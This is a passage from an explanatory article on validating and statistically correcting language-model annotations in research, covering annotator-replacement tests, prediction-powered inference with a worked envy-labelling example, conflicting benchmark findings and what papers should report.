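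Kappa also depends on how common the concept is. If only 5% of the passages were envious, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a kappa of 0.34 for possessions and 0.58 for talent. Differences in timing between coders can lower kappa too. Thomas and colleagues describe classroom videos on which coders agreed more than 90% of the time but had low kappas, apparently because they marked the start of an event at slightly different moments. A similar problem is likely when people mark individual tokens.

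### Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

People also disagree with one another, so it's hard to know how much agreement to require from a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with individual raters rather than with a fixed threshold. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts, and leaves out one person at a time.

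Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 passages, and the test leaves out Ana. For each passage, a program compares how well Ana's label and the model's label match Ben's and Chloe's. Say the model's label matches better on 8 passages, Ana's matches better on 10, and the two tie on 82. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Ana on 90% of passages, and she does at least as well as the model on 92%.

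The model wins against Ana if its percentage is significantly above hers minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. An ε of 0.15 lowers the threshold from Ana's 92% to 77%. The model's 90% is three standard errors above 77%, so it wins even though Ana did slightly better. The model passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for testing several of them.

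On two of the ten datasets, none of the six models passed with plain prompts. Results also varied between concepts within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process them passed on colour but did poorly on shape, so passing on one concept doesn't show that a model will pass on another.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every text. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how far agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, so if the human panel has a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for any number of raters) of 0.60, the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. About 100 texts are often enough for the test. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of the combinations tested passed with a standard prompt,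 and 47% passed with the best of five prompts.

Neither test answers the envy group's question. The labelling model in the table is right 90% of the time. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are equally accurate and everyone's mistakes are independent, the model will usually pass the test of Calderon and colleagues, because that test does not measure which way the errors go in each group. The study would still report a false ten-point gap. Baumann and colleagues found on real data that passing the test did not guarantee correct conclusions.

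### Correcting the gap

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use all the cheap labels without keeping their bias. For a simple rate, the method is one line:

corrected rate = mean model label over all texts + mean of (human label − model label) over the sample

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. In the example, people rejected 15 passages about possessions that the model had accepted as envious and found five envious ones that it had missed. For passages about talent, they rejected five and found 15.

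possessions: 0.55 + (5 − 15)/200 = 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50

talent: 0.45 + (15 − 5)/200 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50

The gap is gone. A real sample won't match the expected counts exactly, so the corrected gap needs an interval. The variance for each group, with n human labels and N model labels, is

Var(human − model)/n + Var(model)/N

The difference between the two labels is 1 or −1 on a tenth of the sample and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The variance of the model's labels is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group therefore has

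0.0975/200 + 0.2475/10,000 = 0.000512

and the 95% interval for the gap is zero plus or minus 1.96 × √(2 × 0.000512) = 0.063, or about six points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the human sample, so labelling another 100,000 passages with the model would barely narrow it. With the 200 human labels per group alone, the interval is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/200) = 0.098, about ten points either way. To match the corrected interval without the model, people would have to label about 490 passages per group.

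The correction can also backfire. *PPI++* (2023) points out that when the model's labels are poor, the corrected interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. The remedy is a weight, λ, on the model's labels:

rate = human mean on the sample + λ × (model mean over all texts − model mean on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model's labels. The best λ depends on how closely the two kinds of label vary together, and the researchers estimate it from the sample. The table shows the expected gap and its 95% margin in percentage points, assuming the same error rates and no true difference.

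| Estimate of the gap | Half the passages envious | 5% envious |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 10 ± 1.4 | 10 ± 1.0 |
| Human labels alone, 200 per group | 0 ± 9.8 | 0 ± 4.3 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0 ± 6.3 | 0 ± 5.9 |
| Corrected, best λ | 0 ± 5.9 | 0 ± 3.6 |

When envy is rare, most of the model's positive labels are wrong, and the plain correction does worse than ignoring the model. The weighted correction is therefore the better default.

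The method's main advantage is that it assumes nothing about how the labelling model errs, but it does have other requirements. The 400 passages must be a random sample of the passages the conclusion covers. The group must have fixed the model and the prompt without looking at these human labels, because a prompt revised to fit them will seem to need less correction than it does. The human labels must measure what the study is about. The sample must also be large enough for the usual normal approximation. At a rate of 5%, 200 passages contain only about ten envious ones, so the figures in the last column are optimistic.

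The correction also fixes only the estimate. The labels stay wrong, and a probe trained on them has still learned to detect the topic. But the same formula can correct the probe's measured accuracy if the sample comes from the probe's test set. If the probe matches the labelling model on 95% of all test passages, and within the sample it matches the model on 94% and the human labels on 88%, its estimated accuracy is 95 + (88 − 94) = 89%.

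### Whether correction is worth it

Baumann and colleagues are sceptical. In their replication of social-science labelling tasks, the share of wrong conclusions ran from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. Each figure is half the sum of three error rates: false positives among the hypotheses where human labels show no difference, and missed and reversed effects among those where they do. For GPT-4o,

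(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%)/2 = 31.2%

Assigning labels at random gives 53% on this measure, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was within 10% of the human figure in only 2.7% of cases.

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Mixing human labels with the model's without any correction left false positives at 30% to 38%. Using only 100 human labels reduced them to about 10%. They conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than sophisticated corrections do.

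But in their detailed results, one correction, confidence-driven inference, kept false positives at about the intended 5% with the same 100 labels. It uses the model's stated confidence to choose texts for people to label. The stronger objection to corrections is that they miss real effects, up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. False positives are easy to avoid if missing effects doesn't matter. Random labels, for example, produced only 8% false positives but missed 93% of the effects. Counting both kinds of error, 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time on average, less often than any method that used a model.

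Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If the true gap in the envy study were five points, the corrected analysis would detect it about one time in three, and human labels alone would detect it one time in six. In theory, then, the correction should miss fewer effects than human labels alone, but Baumann and colleagues found that it missed more.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, got results closer to the theory. They used four datasets and four labelling models, and measured how close each method came to the regression coefficients from a full set of expert labels. On average, prediction-powered inference came closer than the expert sample alone at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), a related correction that Baumann and colleagues also tested, came closer still on average, but on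 a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert sample alone at every size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain this, and the agreement between experts and model did not predict it.

Differences in design may account for much of the conflict. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues started at 200 expert labels because the corrections were unstable below that, so the 100-label comparison falls in the unstable range. Baumann and colleagues did not test prediction-powered inference. None of their tasks used more than about 10,000 texts, so a sample of 1,000 human labels was at least a tenth of the data, and up to 70% of it on smaller tasks. They judged every method against the human labels for the whole dataset, which gave such a large sample an advantage. The envy group has 50 passages for every human label, which is the kind of dataset the corrections are meant for.

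A study can report both the analysis of human labels alone and the weighted correction, and decide beforehand which is the main result. Baumann and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels when missed effects are the greater worry, as in replication studies. That advice is harder to accept, because replacing 400 of the 20,000 labels with human ones would shrink the false gap only from 10 points to 9.8.

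### Why more models can't replace the sample

Running several labelling models is cheaper than hiring readers and reveals some errors. If two models disagree on 20% of yes-or-no labels, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. But agreement puts no upper limit on the error rate, because two models with the same association between envy and possessions could agree on every passage, and both sets of labels would show the ten-point gap.

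*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to measure how often interpretability papers word their findings more strongly than their methods allow, for instance by writing "encodes" when a probe has shown only a correlation. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found such wording in 53.5% of them. Seven models then coded the same claims again from a fixed prompt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 for the strength of the method and 0.56 for the strength of the wording. The researchers had set a target of 0.6 in advance.

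The seven models' estimates ranged from 34% (DeepSeek V3) to 66% (Mistral Large). Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found 42% this time. An alpha near 0.6 can therefore occur even when one model finds the problem almost twice as often as another. Joshi and colleagues call the replication "a *consistency check*, not a validity guarantee", because all the models were trained on much of the same literature. They also write that using seven models limits how large a systematic bias could be, but this is true only of biases that differ between the models.

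People judged only about 25 of the 186 claims. These came from the five papers that the researchers had used as worked examples in the models' instructions, so they are a poor test of how the models code claims from other papers. The full set was small enough for two people to have coded all of it.

*DECODE* uses agreement between models to help people check descriptions of SAE features. Three models describe each feature, and a program groups similar phrases. A phrase counts fully if all three models produce it, half if two do, and not at all if only one does. A display shows this consensus next to the texts and three explanation scores, and people decide whether the description is right. Kim, Lee and colleagues treat consensus as a proxy for reliability but warn that it may reflect biases the models share. They added the scores as a second check, although Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three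 models that wrote the descriptions, also did the scoring.

The trial with three experts covered 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. An automatic rule based on score thresholds identified only 10% of the features that respond to no coherent pattern, and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts' labels, combined with automatic labels for the features they hadn't read, identified 67% to 87%. A classifier trained on each expert's judgements produced those automatic labels, which were poor. Their macro-F1 (where 1 is perfect) was 0.23 to 0.29 on the features used for the comparison, while the labels that experts assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65. The reference answers behind these scores came from Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers, who consulted Claude's reasons before settling each label, so they aren't independent of a model either.

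A second labelling model is still useful for finding passages that people should read in addition to the random sample, such as those the two models label differently, but it doesn't reduce the size of the random sample needed.

### When people are wrong or disagree

The corrected rate estimates what these raters would have said if they had read all 20,000 passages. If they make random mistakes on 5% of the passages in both groups, a true gap of ten points shrinks to nine. If they are more likely to see envy in a story about a car, the corrected rate will include that association. High agreement among the raters doesn't rule this out. Thomas and colleagues give the example of coders who define a pupil's engagement as raising a hand, agree almost perfectly, and miss every quiet pupil who is paying attention. The swap test also works on people, with some raters reading the passage with the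 neighbour's new car and others reading it with the neighbour's new job.

When raters discuss their labels until everyone agrees, the labels look better than they are. Thomas and colleagues object that this can remove real ambiguity from the data, and that the final kappa may show only that the raters have learned one another's habits. Discussion is a good way to revise a definition on practice passages, but for the sample itself, the group should report the agreement from before any discussion.

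If readers still disagree, the group doesn't have to choose one answer. If two of three raters call the jealous husband envious, his passage can have a human label of 0.67. The correction works unchanged, since it only averages differences, and the result becomes the average share of readers who see envy. If one kind of reader sees envy where another doesn't, a single average hides that, and the group should report the two separately. For this case, Omar and colleagues propose a version of their test that compares the model with each group of raters in turn. They recommend against using the main test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement for a model to reproduce.

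Baumann and colleagues found no relation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is weak evidence either way about whether high agreement shows that a task is safe to automate. They had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so most of the tasks with several annotators had perfect agreement by construction.

### What a paper should report

- The texts from which the researchers drew the human sample, the method of selection, and the number in each group.
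- Who the raters were, what they could see, how many labelled each text, and how well they agreed before discussion.
- The four counts of human and model labels, separately for each group that the study compares.
- The main result from the model's labels, from the human labels alone and after correction, each with its interval.
- Every labelling model and prompt that the researchers tried, with exact versions, and whether they used any of the sample to choose among them.
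- The texts with both sets of labels, including each rater's own, so that others can repeat the correction.
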